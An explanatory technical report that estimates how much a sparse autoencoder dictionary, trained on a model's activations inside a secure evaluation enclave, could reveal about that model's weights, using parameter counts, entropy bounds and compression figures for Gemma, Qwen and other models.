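# How much a sparse autoencoder dictionary reveals about a model's weights

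## Dictionaries, weights and three meanings of information

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one. Language models compute with long vectors of numbers that mean little to a human reader. An SAE rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Some of these directions correspond to things a person can name, such as text in French, which has made SAEs a common tool in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. A dictionary can hold more numbers than the layer it describes, so one question is whether someone could recover the layer from the dictionary alone.

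How much a dictionary reveals about a model's weights becomes a practical question when an outside researcher trains one on a closed model inside a secure enclave and asks to take it out. An enclave is a machine whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even the company running it cannot read it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave that kept the weights inside and released only aggregate scores. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes deeper access, through an interface that would expose internal signals but not the raw parameters, and a controlled channel for whatever leaves. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a proposed harness that would let an auditor record activations, which are all that ordinary SAE training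 needs.

### Weights and activations

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of d numbers, where d is the model width, and passes it through a stack of layers. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part computes a vector from the stream and adds it back.

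Attention moves information between token positions. Three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at position t with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and converts the comparisons into positive proportions a_ts that sum to one. It then averages the values in those proportions, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back to width d:

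x_t ← x_t + W_O Σ_s a_ts W_V x_s

Real models do this in several "heads" at once, each with its own slice of the four matrices.

The MLP works on one position at a time. One matrix usually widens the vector, a fixed nonlinear function φ acts on every coordinate, and a second matrix brings the vector back to width d:

x ← x + W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Each coordinate of the vector between the two matrices is called a neuron. (Many recent models add a third, gating matrix, and nearly all rescale the vector before each part, but the formulas here leave both out.) After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

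All these matrices and bias vectors are the model's weights. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes weights, which stay fixed once the model is in use, from activations, which are the values that flow through the network on a given input. A prompt of 500 tokens produces 500 activation vectors at every site, and the next prompt produces a different set.

### The autoencoder and its loss

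To train an SAE, a researcher first picks a site. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs for every layer of Google's openly available Gemma 3 models and used three sites per layer: the joined outputs of the attention heads just before W_O, the output of the MLP after rescaling, and the residual stream after the MLP. Given an activation x at the chosen site, the SAE computes a code c and then a reconstruction x̂:

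c = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = D c + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has M rows and the decoder matrix D has M columns, where M, the dictionary size, is much larger than the width of x. Row i of W_enc helps determine how strongly feature i fires, and column i of D, written d_i, is the direction that feature i contributes. In the SAEs of McDougall and colleagues, the function σ is a JumpReLU, which returns its input if it exceeds a threshold θ_i, learned separately for each feature, and returns zero otherwise. Most of the code is therefore zero. If only features 7 and 40 fire, with strengths 2 and 0.5, the reconstruction is 2d_7 + 0.5d_40 + b_dec.

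Training adjusts W_enc, b_enc, θ, D and b_dec to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the number of features that fire. Versions differ in the second term. Early SAEs penalised the total strength of the code instead of the count, so shrinking the strengths also reduced the penalty. McDougall and colleagues penalise the squared distance between the count and a chosen target.

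None of these terms contains the model's weights. The loss is built from x, x̂ and c, and the last two depend only on x and the SAE's own parameters. The weights affect the dictionary only by producing x, so the dictionary can reveal something about the weights only through the activations. A researcher could save the activations to a file, delete the model, train the SAE from the file and get the same dictionary. Two different models that produced the same file would also yield the same dictionary, given the same training settings and random seed.

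There is an exception. McDougall and colleagues fine-tune a few of their SAEs "end to end", with a loss that also compares the model's next-token predictions before and after the reconstruction replaces the true activation:

L = (MSE + αβ·KL) / (1 + β)

Here MSE is the reconstruction error, KL measures how far the predictions move, β sets how much that movement counts, and α puts the two quantities on the same scale. Computing the gradient requires backpropagating through the model's layers above the site, so the loss depends on those layers' weights. This can change the dictionary substantially. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a case in which an ordinary SAE used 593 features for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained on outputs and later activations used two. Scrambling that direction barely changed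 the model's output, so describing it finely would have done little to reduce the second SAE's loss. Whoever reviews the researcher's request should ask which loss was used to train the dictionary.

Two related tools approximate parts of the model itself. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, which makes it an approximate working copy of that part of the layer. Parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices into simple pieces. Shi and colleagues describe one such decomposition of a small language model, which turned about 28 million parameters into 38,912 pieces, each the product of one column and one row. Anyone who has all the pieces can add them up to get the weights, or something very close to them, which is not possible with the entries of an SAE dictionary.

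### What a release may contain

"Taking the dictionary out" could mean exporting D and nothing else, or it could mean exporting everything the researcher computed along the way.

| Item | What it holds | What goes into computing it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | D and b_dec: M directions and one offset | Activations, through SAE training |
| Encoder and thresholds | W_enc, b_enc and θ: the rule that turns an activation into a code | Activations, through SAE training |
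| Firing rates | For each feature, the share of tokens on which it fires | Codes over a sample of text |
| Co-firing table | For each pair of features, the share of tokens on which both fire | Codes over a sample of text |
| Token-effect table | For each feature, how much its direction raises or lowers each token's logit | D and the unembedding matrix |

The encoder adds some information beyond what the decoder contains. McDougall and colleagues initialize it as the transpose of D and then let the two diverge, so its rows are further numbers fitted to the same activations. The biases and thresholds add something smaller. For training, McDougall and colleagues divide all activations at a site by one fixed number, then rescale the trained SAE to accept raw activations. Because they keep the columns of D at length one, only the biases and thresholds can absorb that number. These therefore depend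 on the typical length of the site's activations, unlike the directions in D.

Firing rates are only M numbers, one per feature. A co-firing table has an entry for every pair of features. If each entry is the average product of the two features' strengths instead of a count, the table is the second-moment matrix of the codes.

The token-effect table differs from the rest because the researcher calculates it directly from a weight matrix, multiplying the unembedding matrix by d_i. The multiplication is exact, but at an early layer it ignores everything the later layers would do to the direction, so the table is only a rough guide to behaviour there. Feature browsers tend to show only the few tokens at the top of each list, whereas the full table has one number per feature per token.

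McDougall and colleagues published their trained SAEs under a permissive licence. Gemma 3's weights were already public, so nobody had to decide whether the SAEs revealed them, as the owner of a closed model has to.

### Three questions inside one word

The amount of information a dictionary holds about a model can mean how many numbers the file contains, how many bits those numbers need, or how far the file narrows down the possible weights. These measures can differ enormously.

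The worry about large dictionaries starts with counting the numbers they contain, which is easy but reveals little by itself. Shi and colleagues point out that the ratio of directions to dimensions, which this report calls the expansion factor, counts candidate directions and does not by itself specify information content.

Bits depend on precision. Suppose each coordinate of a vector lies between −R and R, and differences smaller than δ are lost in noise or rounding. Each coordinate can then take about 1 + 2R/δ distinguishable values, and a vector of d coordinates carries at most

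d · log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits.

With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, there are 201 values per coordinate, or roughly 7.7 bits, regardless of how many decimal places the file stores. If the numbers follow a pattern, the true number of bits is lower.

Narrowing is how much the release reduces the set of weight settings that the receiver considers possible for the model. A setting remains possible only if it would have led to exactly this release, given the same text and the same SAE training run. If only one setting remains, the release determines the weights. If nearly all of them remain, it reveals almost nothing about the weights, whatever the size of the file.

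Two artificial cases show how much the three meanings can differ. In the first, the file for D stores a million numbers from a pseudo-random generator that starts from a 64-bit seed. A short program can rebuild the file from the seed, and the file doesn't narrow down the model's possible weights at all. The second case is the message "the model is Gemma 3 4B". It needs fewer than 200 bits, but it gives the receiver about four billion weights, because anyone can download them.

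The number of bits in a message limits how much it can reveal. A message of B bits can sort the possibilities into at most 2^B groups. The Gemma message in the second case needs so few bits because the list of public models is short. The receiver has no such list for a private model, so a release with far fewer bits than the weights need cannot determine all of them. But a dictionary with more than enough bits to encode a layer may still leave most of that layer undetermined.

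### Identifiable quantities and symmetries

Levine calls a statistical model identifiable when distinct parameters give distinct distributions of data. Similarly, a single weight, a matrix or a product of matrices is identifiable from a release if no other value of it would have produced the same release. When a quantity is not identifiable, the reason is usually a symmetry, which is a change to the weights that leaves everything observed unchanged.

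A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to see one. Network A computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = 3h₁ + h₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Network B computes

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = ½h₁ + 3h₂.

For the input (3, 1), the neurons of A take the values 4 and 2, and y = 12 + 2 = 14. The neurons of B take the values 4 and 4, and y = 2 + 12 = 14. The outputs agree on every other input as well, because B is A with the neurons in the opposite order, and with one neuron's incoming weights doubled and its outgoing weight halved. The halving cancels the doubling because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell whether that neuron's incoming weights are 1 and −1 or 2 and −2, but can determine the product of incoming and outgoing weights, which is the same in both networks.

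Some symmetries leave the weights much less constrained. Levine describes a weight matrix with a column of zeros. Such a matrix ignores one coordinate of its input, so the row that produces this coordinate in the preceding matrix could hold any numbers. For example, if the weight from h₂ to y in network A were zero, nothing downstream would depend on h₂, so the incoming weights of h₂ could be anything.

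Whether a change counts as a symmetry depends on what data the observer has. An SAE trained on y would get identical data from A and B, but one trained on the neurons would get different data, which could be used to distinguish the networks. The MLP site in *Gemma Scope 2* is the MLP's output, so reordering the MLP's neurons does not affect the dictionary.

Rotation, by contrast, changes the dictionary but not the model's outputs. If someone rotates the whole residual stream of a transformer and adjusts every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, with the rescaling factors absorbed into those matrices, the model produces the same outputs from rotated activations. The columns of a matching dictionary rotate with the activations, though the angles between the columns stay the same. D therefore reveals the coordinate system the model happens to use, which the outputs leave undetermined.

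All of this assumes that D is settled, which may not be true. Shi and colleagues distinguish between reading a feature's value from an activation and identifying the direction that generated it, up to order, sign and scale. The reading can be highly accurate even when the direction has not been identified. In that case, several dictionaries fit the same activations about equally well, and the SAE's starting values and training settings determine which one it learns. That part of D is evidence about the SAE's training run, and no analysis can make it evidence about the model's weights.

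## Parameter counts of dictionaries and of the layers they describe

People who suspect that a large dictionary reveals the weights of the layer it came from are usually thinking of file sizes. The sizes of the dictionary and the layer both follow from the shapes of a few matrices, so anyone with the model's published configuration can compare them by hand.

### The ratio for a classic layer

In an SAE on the residual stream, each of the M rows of W_enc and M columns of D contains d numbers, so the two matrices together hold 2dM numbers. The biases and thresholds add 2M + d more. These make up about 0.1% of the total or less in every case below, so the counts leave them out.

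In a classic transformer layer, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are all d × d, which makes 4d² weights. The MLP widens the vector to 4d coordinates, so W_in and W_out hold 4d² weights each. The layer has about 12d² weights in all, and the ratio of SAE to layer is

2dM / 12d² = M / (6d),

or one sixth of the expansion factor. With a width of 1,000 and 16,000 features, for example, the SAE has 32 million parameters and the layer has 12 million, so the ratio is about 2.7. A researcher who exports only D takes out half as many numbers, and the ratio drops to M/(12d). The full SAE therefore outgrows the layer once the expansion factor passes 6, and the decoder alone does so once it passes 12.

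### Gated MLPs, grouped attention and experts

Few current models have exactly this layer. A gated MLP has three matrices instead of two. Grouped attention makes several query heads share one key head and one value head, which shrinks W_K and W_V. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP with many small ones, called experts. It also adds a router, a small matrix used to pick a few experts for each token.

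It is easiest to handle all of these by counting vectors. Every large matrix in such a layer either reads from the residual stream or writes to it, so one of its sides has length d. The layer is then a stack of vectors of length d, just as the SAE is. If the layer has N of them, the ratio is 2M/N. For a layer with h_q query heads, h_k key heads and the same number of value heads, all of size s, and a gated MLP with m neurons,

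N = 2s(h_q + h_k) + 3m.

In the classic layer N is 12d, which gives M/(6d) again.

*Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) lists the matrix shapes of Gemma 3 27B, which has a width of 5,376. W_Q and W_O contribute 4,096 vectors of that length each, W_K and W_V 2,048 each, and the three MLP matrices 21,504 each. That makes 76,800 vectors, or about 413 million weights, per layer. The model's 62 layers should therefore hold 25.6 billion weights, and Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same figure for parameters outside the embeddings.

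*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs that the Qwen team at Alibaba trained on the residual stream after every layer of two further models. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, has a width of 4,096. Qwen's published configuration gives it 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and an MLP with 12,288 neurons, so N is 47,104 and each layer has 193 million weights. Its 36 layers have 6.9 billion weights in total, which fits a model of about 8 billion parameters once the embedding and unembedding matrices are added.

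Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with a width of only 2,048. A configuration on Hugging Face lists 128 experts per layer, with 768 neurons each. In each layer, the experts contribute 3 × 768 × 128 = 294,912 vectors, attention contributes 9,216, and the router contributes 128. Each layer therefore has 623 million weights, and the 48 layers together have 29.9 billion, which matches the figure on Qwen's model card.

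The table reads "16k", "64K" and similar labels as powers of two, so that 64K means 65,536. Parameter counts are in billions.

| Model | Features (M) | Expansion factor | SAE | Layer | SAE ÷ layer | Decoder ÷ layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 16k | 3 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 256k | 49 | 2.82 | 0.41 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1m | 195 | 11.27 | 0.41 | 27.3 | 13.7 |
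| Qwen3-8B | 64K | 16 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32K | 16 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128K | 64 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The classic formula works fairly well for the two dense models (those without experts). It predicts a ratio of 2.7 for Qwen3-8B and 32.5 for the largest Gemma dictionary, and the true ratios are 2.8 and 27.3. Gating makes the layer bigger and grouped attention makes it smaller, so they partly cancel. The formula fails for the mixture of experts. With an expansion factor of 64, it predicts an SAE almost eleven times the size of the layer, but the SAE is smaller than the layer. This SAE has exactly as many parameters as the Qwen3-8B SAE, because it has twice as many features and half the width, so the two models' ratios differ only because their layers do.

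### Which weights belong in the comparison

For a question about recovering weights, the right size for the expert layer is its full parameter count, even though most of the layer is idle on any given token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts per token, so about 57 million of the layer's weights take part, and the 128K SAE is more than nine times that size. But the experts change from token to token, and the SAE trains on a great many tokens, so its training activations depend on far more than eight experts. Someone who wanted to copy the layer would also need all 128.

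Comparing a residual-stream dictionary with a single layer is a convention, since the residual stream after a layer carries the output of that layer and every earlier one. McDougall and colleagues trained their million-feature SAEs for Gemma 3 27B at four depths, the first after 17 layers and the last after 54. Each SAE has 11.3 billion weights, 27 times as many as one layer. The first 17 layers together have 7.0 billion weights, and the first 54 have 22.3 billion, about twice as many as the SAE.

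At narrower sites, a dictionary can have more parameters than the layer's weights that determine the activations there. The joined outputs of the attention heads in Gemma 3 27B have 4,096 coordinates, and a 16k SAE there, the smallest in the suite, has 134 million parameters. That is about three times the 44 million weights in W_Q, W_K and W_V, the matrices within that layer on which these activations depend.

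### Whole suites and whole models

Totals for a whole release sound more alarming. McDougall and colleagues reported in December 2025 that *Gemma Scope 2* had involved training over 1 trillion parameters. That is more than twenty times the size of the five Gemma 3 models it covers, whose nominal sizes total about 44 billion parameters. The first edition, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), had a similar imbalance, with more than 400 SAEs and hundreds of billions of parameters for two models of 2 and 9 billion.

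Most of the trillion parameters come from training many SAEs on the same layers. For every layer of the 27B base model, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites, with two dictionary sizes and two sparsity targets at each. That makes twelve SAEs per layer and 744 in all, and multiplying out their sizes gives about 1.03 trillion parameters. These SAEs alone account for the reported figure, which must be a loose lower bound because the suite also includes transcoders with and without an extra linear path, versions fine-tuned for the chat models, dictionaries that span several layers, and a few repeats with different random seeds.

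Two SAEs that differ only in their sparsity target describe the same activations, so there is no reason to expect both together to reveal twice as much as one. A fairer comparison counts one residual-stream SAE per layer. With 16k features each, the 62 SAEs have 10.9 billion parameters, less than half of the layers' 25.6 billion. With 256k features each, they have 175 billion, nearly seven times as many as the layers.

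The *Qwen-Scope* suite has a little over twice as many parameters as the models it covers, compared with more than twenty times as many for *Gemma Scope 2*. Its 14 groups of SAEs cover seven models, with two SAEs for each layer, and total about 253 billion parameters, while the models have a nominal total of 113 billion. The Qwen team used one site per layer and smaller dictionaries, and two of its seven models are mixtures of experts.

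### Dictionaries for models of undisclosed width

Two of the best-known large dictionaries describe closed models whose widths are not public. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. It has 32 million × d parameters. If GPT-4 had classic layers, the ratio would be

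16,000,000 / (6d) ≈ 2.7 million / d,

which exceeds one for any width below 2.7 million. No published language model comes anywhere near that width. GPT-4's layer design is undisclosed too, however, and if its layers had the same proportions as those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ratio would be about twelve times smaller.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which first appeared in 2024, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE has 68 million × d parameters, where d is the model's width. That is about 5.7 million / d times as many as the layer has under the classic formula of 12d² parameters per layer. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives two outside guesses for d, 12,000 if Sonnet shares GPT-3's architecture and about 8,200 if it is close to Llama 70B. The expansion factor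 would be roughly 2,800 with the first guess and 4,100 with the second. Neither guess has been confirmed, so d is best left as a variable.

These sizes also include "dead" features, which both papers define as features that have not activated in 10 million tokens. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million Claude features were alive, compared with 93 percent of their own 16 million. Counting only live features, the GPT-4 dictionary is larger, at about 15 million. When Gao and colleagues left out their measures against dead features, as many as 90 percent of the features died in some runs, leaving only a tenth of the dictionary in use.

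The shape of a residual-stream dictionary reveals the model's width, d, because D has one row for each coordinate of the activations. Gao and colleagues released their SAEs for open models, but for GPT-4 they released only a tool for browsing the features. If they had also published the GPT-4 decoder, its row count would have revealed d.

### What the counts can show

If each number in the dictionary carries as many bits as each weight in the layer, a 16k dictionary for Gemma 3 27B is too small to specify an arbitrary layer of that model, since it holds 176 million numbers and the layer has 413 million weights. This limit applies only to the layer as a whole. The same dictionary has sixteen times as many numbers as W_K, which has 11 million weights, so the counts don't rule out that it determines W_K completely. The limit also weakens if the layer's weights follow a pattern and can be described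 in fewer bits than their number suggests.

If a dictionary has more parameters than the layer it describes, that shows only that the dictionary's file is large enough to store the layer's weights. The more the dictionary's parameters can be compressed, the less of that capacity they use.

The ratio is also a poor measure because the person who trains the SAE chooses M. In the model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google lists residual-stream SAEs in four widths and suggests 64k or 256k for most users. For Gemma 3 27B, going from the smallest width to the largest raises the ratio from 0.43 to 27.3 without changing the model's weights. A researcher could raise it to 1,000 by training 38.4 million features, not many more than Templeton and colleagues used. Groups also choose different widths for closely related models. *Qwen-Scope* has 32K features per layer for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B.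 For the instruction-tuned version, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16K and 65K features in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. At the attention sites, the larger dictionary preserved the model's performance less consistently than the smaller one when its reconstructions replaced the real activations.

Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need a larger dictionary size M to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of features firing per token is fixed. A dictionary's size and error together might therefore hint at the model's size. But the trainer decides what error is acceptable and can choose a larger dictionary than that error requires.

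Gao and colleagues also describe the extreme case, a dictionary with infinitely many features, spread so densely that some column points almost exactly along any possible activation. One feature per token is then enough for perfect reconstruction, and they call such a dictionary "completely structure-less and uninteresting". The same columns would work equally well for every other model of that width, so the dictionary reveals nothing about the model except its width, even though it has infinitely many parameters.

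## How many bits a dictionary needs

Trained weights need fewer bits than their storage format gives them, and the same is probably true of dictionary entries.

### Compressed sizes

Most current models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the rough size of the number), and seven give the remaining digits. Eight bits allow 256 exponents, but most weights are similar in size and share a handful of them. *LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 9 to 11 exponents covered at least 99% of each of the largest groups of weights in the language model Nemotron-H-8B.

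Shannon entropy measures how far such a skew lets a file shrink. For a quantity X with probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and no lossless code can use fewer bits per value on average. *ZipServ* (2026) gives an exponent entropy of 2.57 to 2.74 bits for models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The sign and the remaining digits barely compress, according to *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025), so an exact copy of a weight takes about 10.6 bits instead of 16.

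Those figures are for model weights, but dictionary entries should compress about as well. The saving requires only a roughly bell-shaped spread of values, and Zhu and colleagues calculate that Gaussian numbers in bfloat16 need 10.46 bits each. Applying 10.6 bits to the weights and 10.46 to the decoder entries gives these sizes for Gemma 3 27B:

| File | Numbers | At 16 bits each | Compressed without loss |
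|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 413 million | 0.83 GB | 0.55 GB |
| Decoder, 16k features | 88 million | 0.18 GB | 0.12 GB |
| Decoder, 256k features | 1.4 billion | 2.8 GB | 1.8 GB |
| Decoder, 1m features | 5.6 billion | 11.3 GB | 7.4 GB |

Everything shrinks by about a third, so the ratios between dictionary and layer hardly change.

### The information bound

Entropy also limits what a dictionary can reveal. Let W be the weights and F the released file, and suppose the receiver starts with a probability for every possible value of each. The information that F gives about W is the receiver's uncertainty about W before the release, minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

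I(W; F) = H(W) − H(W | F)

This quantity, called mutual information, is symmetric, so it also equals

I(W; F) = H(F) − H(F | W).

Neither H(W | F) nor H(F | W) can be negative, because the weights and the file both consist of finitely many bits. Therefore

I(W; F) ≤ min(H(W), H(F)).

No lossless code has an average length below H(F). The dictionary's information about the weights therefore cannot exceed its own compressed size or the entropy of the weights, whichever is smaller. (The receiver has to know the compression method in advance. Otherwise a decompressor with the dictionary built into it would make any file look tiny.)

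The 16k decoder in the table can reveal at most 0.12 GB of information about the layer, about a fifth of the 0.55 GB an exact copy takes. For the million-feature decoder, the limit is the full 0.55 GB, so the bound doesn't rule out recovering the whole layer.

### What the text and the seed contribute

The true figure can be far below the bound because the second equation subtracts H(F | W), the uncertainty about the dictionary that remains once all the weights are known. This uncertainty comes from the text that the researcher ran through the model and from the random seed.

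*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) uses a toy model in which every activation is a sum of fixed concept directions and the data determine only which concepts occur together. The best dictionary still depends on the data, because an SAE with a limit on active features can lower its error by merging two concepts that often appear together into one column. Training SAEs on two different collections of text could therefore produce different columns from the same model.

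The seed sets the SAE's starting values and greatly affects which features it learns. Mendoza-Smith (2026) found in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* that 68% of the features in one ordinary SAE had no close match in another with a different seed. A 64-bit seed can add at most 64 bits to the file's entropy, but a practical compressor cannot recover the seed, so the seed's effects inflate the compressed size and make the bound looser than it needs to be.

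The researcher who trained the SAE usually knows the text, the seed and the code. If the training is exactly repeatable, the model's weights are the only unknown, so every bit the researcher gains from the dictionary is about them. Those bits may still describe complicated mixtures of many weights without determining any single weight, and using them would mean working backwards through all of SAE training.

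### Dictionaries with fewer learned values

Lossless compression keeps a dictionary as it is, but a researcher who will accept a different dictionary can save far more bits. Mendoza-Smith's Expander SAE fixes most of the decoder's entries at zero. Before training, a program randomly picks a few coordinates in each column, and only those entries can change. The design is named after the expander graphs that describe such patterns of connections. Its encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so it adds no second matrix.

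Mendoza-Smith trained Expander SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary (dense) decoder with 16,384 features has 33.6 million learned values. The Expander decoder has seven learned values per column, or 114,688 in total, which is 293 times fewer.

Mendoza-Smith compared the two SAEs by replacing the model's activations with each one's reconstructions and measuring the next-token loss (cross-entropy). The score is 1 if the loss matches the untouched model's and 0 if it is as bad as with the activations set to zero. The Expander SAE scored 0.828 and the dense SAE 0.983, so the Expander kept 84% of the dense SAE's recovery. That percentage makes the Expander look better than it is. The untouched model's loss was 2.29 and the zeroed model's 15.98, so the scores correspond to losses of about 4.6 for the Expander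 and 2.5 for the dense SAE. On Llama-3.2-1B, the Expander with seven values per column did worse, scoring about 0.6 against more than 0.95 for the dense SAE.

The Qwen SAE has 133,120 learned numbers, including biases, which take up 2.1 million bits at 16 bits each. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so each layer has roughly 80 million weights, which take up about 850 million bits after compression. The SAE can therefore hold at most about 0.25% of the information in a layer.

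The mask, the pattern of permitted positions, takes almost no space to store, because a program can regenerate it from an 8-byte seed. Listing the positions explicitly at 32 bits each would double the size of a decoder with 32-bit values. The list would still contain no information about the model, because the program draws the positions before training starts.

Unlike a random mask, a mask taken from a trained dictionary depends on the activations, so no short seed can replace it, and it may carry information about the weights. In one control on Pythia-70M, Mendoza-Smith kept the 200 largest of the 512 entries in each column of a dense decoder and retrained only those. This scored 0.934, compared with 0.902 for a random mask of the same size and 0.947 for the dense SAE.

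Mendoza-Smith also trained dense decoders with fewer features, so that they had as many learned values as the Expander SAEs. On Pythia-70M the Expander SAEs scored 0.10 to 0.21 higher. On the larger models the small dense decoders did slightly or moderately better. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, a dense decoder with 240 features scored 0.906, and the matching Expander SAE, with 30 learned values per column, scored 0.894. With 816 features, the dense decoder scored 0.945 and the matching Expander SAE 0.919. Part of the gap came from the encoder. When a slower search procedure chose the features for both, the Expander SAE scored 0.005 higher than the 240-feature decoder.

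Which design performs better matters little for how many bits a dictionary needs. Dictionaries with half a million learned values can achieve much of the performance of one with 33 million. But the small dictionaries contain different features from the large one, so their size doesn't prove that the large one could be compressed that far.

### Fewer bits per value

Another way to shrink a dictionary is to store its numbers less precisely. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (2026), chanind-goodfire, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained 72 SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-3B under eleven combinations of number formats. One test measured how well simple classifiers could solve 113 tasks using only a few SAE features. Cutting the SAE's weights from 32 bits to 16 changed the average score by −0.0010 on Gemma and +0.0009 on Qwen, on a scale where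 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores varied more between reruns with different seeds, by 0.0056 on Gemma and 0.0040 on Qwen.

Rare, unusually large activations were a harder test. At the first token of a sequence, Gemma's activations are nearly 14 times their usual length, and chanind-goodfire kept these tokens out of training. An SAE with 16-bit weights reconstructed them as well as a 32-bit one did, though in a single run. The error grew by a factor of 23 to 66 when the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter, had 8 bits or fewer. This state is not needed after training. Randomising the direction of rounding reduced the error for 8-bit state to about twice the full-precision figure. In the main SAE design, the problem at 8 bits had not shown up on the 113 tasks.

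These failures happen during training, so they are no reason to export a finished dictionary in 32 bits when 16 appear to be enough.

### Scores based on description length

Some researchers already rate SAEs in bits, but mostly they count the bits of the codes. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once and then one code per token, and the total number of bits is the description length. If k of M features are active and each strength takes B bits, a code needs at most about

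k(B + log₂ M) bits,

because each active feature needs a strength and a label. For a GPT-2 SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, that is 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 coordinates directly would take 5,376 bits, although the SAE's version loses some detail.

Fewer active features do not always mean fewer bits. Suppose that concepts A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one feature for each, or it can add a third that fires in place of the other two when A and B occur together. Adding the third always lowers the average number of active features. If A and B occur independently, stating which features fire takes about 0.94 bits per token with two features and 0.95 with three. If 90% of the tokens with A also have B, it takes only 0.60 bits with three features, compared with 0.94 with two.

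The decoder's own bits add almost nothing to such scores. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the codes take more bits as the amount of data grows, while the decoder's size stays fixed. The GPT-2 decoder has 19.2 million entries, or 307 million bits at 16 bits each. By the figures above, using it saves that many bits after about 77,000 tokens, and over a billion tokens it adds 0.3 bits per token. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, include the dictionary in their score for SAEs on the vision model DINOv3, but divide its bits by the number of tokens it serves. They also found that blocks of two to four directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions. Mencattini and colleagues leave the dictionary out, assuming that sender and receiver agreed on it beforehand.

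*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) estimates how many features a layer effectively uses by calculating the entropy of the features' shares of the total activation. A dictionary with a million columns would get a value of 10,000 if 10,000 features shared all the activation equally. Like the description-length scores, this method measures the activations and does not show how many bits of the dictionary concern the weights.

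### Capacity for data and the cost of a copy

A widely quoted estimate of how much a language model can memorise is 3.6 bits per parameter, from *How much do language models memorize?* by Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025). They trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode each string using the model's predictions, and counted the reduction from 704 bits as memorised. As the datasets grew, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training may not find the best possible weights, so the true capacity could be higher.

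Copying a model exactly takes about 10.6 bits per weight, three times the capacity figure. Capacity measures how much information the weights contain about a dataset. By the same inequality as before, it cannot exceed the entropy of the weights, but it can be much lower. Many weight settings, such as those that differ only in the order of the neurons, would store the same strings equally well, and an exact copy has to specify which one the model has. An exact copy also has to include digits that hold little or no data. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 bits to 32, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

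A copy of a layer takes fewer bits if it only has to work, not match the original exactly. Zhu and colleagues note that people often run models with weights rounded to 3 or 4 bits, at some risk to accuracy. A layer of Gemma 3 27B takes 0.21 GB at 4 bits per weight. A full 16k SAE, including the encoder, takes about 0.23 GB after lossless compression, which is enough to hold the 4-bit copy but not an exact one. The decoder alone takes 0.12 GB, which is too small even for a 3-bit copy.

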